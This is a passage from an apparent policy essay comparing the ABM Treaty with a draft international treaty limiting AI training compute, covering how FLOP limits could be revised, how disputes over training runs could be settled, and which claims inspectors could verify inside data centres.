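This would have been useful under the ABM Treaty, where the parties never agreed on a definition of "other physical principles". But governments may not want to join a treaty whose central number can change after they sign. A company could plan a year of work around a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and then find that it had fallen to 5 × 10²³. Legislators who had approved the first figure would find their country bound by a different one. The US Senate objected strongly when Reagan's officials changed the meaning of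 a treaty it had already consented to, and it might not welcome an international official with the power to change the numbers.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* lets a majority of council members present and voting make an urgent change permanent if the council cannot reach consensus within 24 hours. The council has 15 members and a quorum of ten. If only ten attended and all voted, six states could change the limit for everyone, including the United States and China, which would both be unlikely to accept that.

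The paper's draft treaty gives the United States and China each a veto, which makes it easier for them to join but harder to update. If they disagreed about a change, it would lapse after thirty days and the old wording would return. The Americans and Soviets on the Standing Consultative Commission were in much the same position, since they could settle only what both already accepted. Other countries would have to obey limits that the two could rewrite without them. Scher and colleagues leave room for more states on the council, but every new veto would make agreement harder.

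As a compromise, the treaty could let the technical body adjust the limit only within a narrow range. It could, for instance, allow the body to lower the limit by no more than half in any year and require a formal amendment for anything larger. Governments would then know the worst case when they signed. But a sudden advance might call for a larger cut than the rule allows. The paper cites an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind modern language models, reduced the computation needed for a given result about sevenfold.

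### Settling a dispute in time

The draft commits its parties to a dispute-resolution process so that they do not resort to Protective Actions unnecessarily. Whatever form the process takes, the negotiators would have to decide whether training can continue during a dispute. A government could delay its rival's work by complaining if training had to stop, but if it continued, the developer would probably finish before there was a ruling.

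A reasonable design would pause the run for a short, fixed period, perhaps two weeks, while a standing panel decided only whether the declared plan exceeded the limit under the treaty's counting rules. The panel would not have to decide whether anyone had acted in bad faith. If it missed its deadline, the run could proceed, and inspectors would keep a copy of the records.

Great powers seldom accept binding rulings on security, so the panel might only be able to give advice, though even that would be more than the ABM Treaty provided. A published opinion from engineers chosen by both sides would make a weak interpretation of the treaty harder to defend and help other governments tell an honest disagreement from a pretext. The opinion's value would depend on the panel's reputation, which the panel could build by starting with small cases.

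### Turning goals into claims that inspectors can check

A treaty's goals are usually too general for an inspector to verify. Nobody can inspect a data centre and certify that it is not "advancing toward superintelligence". An inspector might be able to check more limited claims, for example about the goal of preventing large changes to old models:

- The run started from the parameters that the developer declared.
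- The chips performed no more than a stated number of operations between two dates.
- The developer used only the code and data that it had disclosed.
- When inspectors repeat part of the run, they get the same result.

Negotiators who write such a list have to decide what they care about. If they leave out a claim about how the developer obtained its data, the omission will be visible before anyone signs. But checking the list cannot settle a disagreement about what belongs on it. Two governments could accept all four claims and still dispute whether the cost of generating the data should count.

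The parties would also have to make a political judgment about how much certainty is enough. Suppose inspectors estimate a run at 9 × 10²³ FLOP, to within 30 per cent, so the true figure could be above the limit. A government that values the treaty and does not expect a small excess to matter may accept the result, but one that fears any excess, or wants a reason to leave, will not. In 1987 Reagan's staff objected to a factor-of-two uncertainty about laser power. Another administration might have accepted it because the weapon was years from use.

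### Where the ABM comparison fails

Satellites could watch the radars and field tests that the 1972 treaty restricted, but a data centre looks much the same from above whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a centre with about 10,000 H100 chips, but finding it would not reveal what the chips were doing. An AI treaty would need inspectors inside the building or monitoring devices in the chips. Scher and colleagues consider two to five more years a reasonable estimate for developing devices that would resist a capable government.

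With that access, however, inspectors could read the code and count the operations, and would know far more about a training run than the Americans ever knew about Krasnoyarsk. Under a well-inspected AI treaty, fewer facts would be in doubt, so a larger share of the disputes would be about what the treaty's words mean.

AI also changes much faster than missile defence did. Neither country could test an exotic missile defence in space during the thirteen years before the Reagan administration reinterpreted the treaty, so the ambiguity did little harm in that time. If the computation needed for a given AI capability falls by two-thirds each year, a limit that seemed cautious at the signing could be too loose before the first review conference.

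Governments controlled all the weapons the ABM Treaty covered, and only two governments had to agree. Private companies train most of the leading AI models, and some publish the parameters for anyone to download. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the MIRI draft's limit. The paper estimates that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. An interpretation that both governments accepted might therefore have little effect unless others accepted it too.

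Negotiators of an AI treaty would have one advantage over those of 1972, who did not know which properties of a laser weapon to measure. Both sides already have a common unit, FLOP, and developers estimate the size of their runs for their own purposes. The open questions concern which operations to count.

A mistake would also be harder to undo. The Soviet Union could stop work on the Krasnoyarsk radar, argue about it for years and still remove the early-warning capability by pulling the radar down. A government that lost a dispute over a training run could delete the model, but a copy fits on a few storage drives, so its rival would have to trust that none remained.
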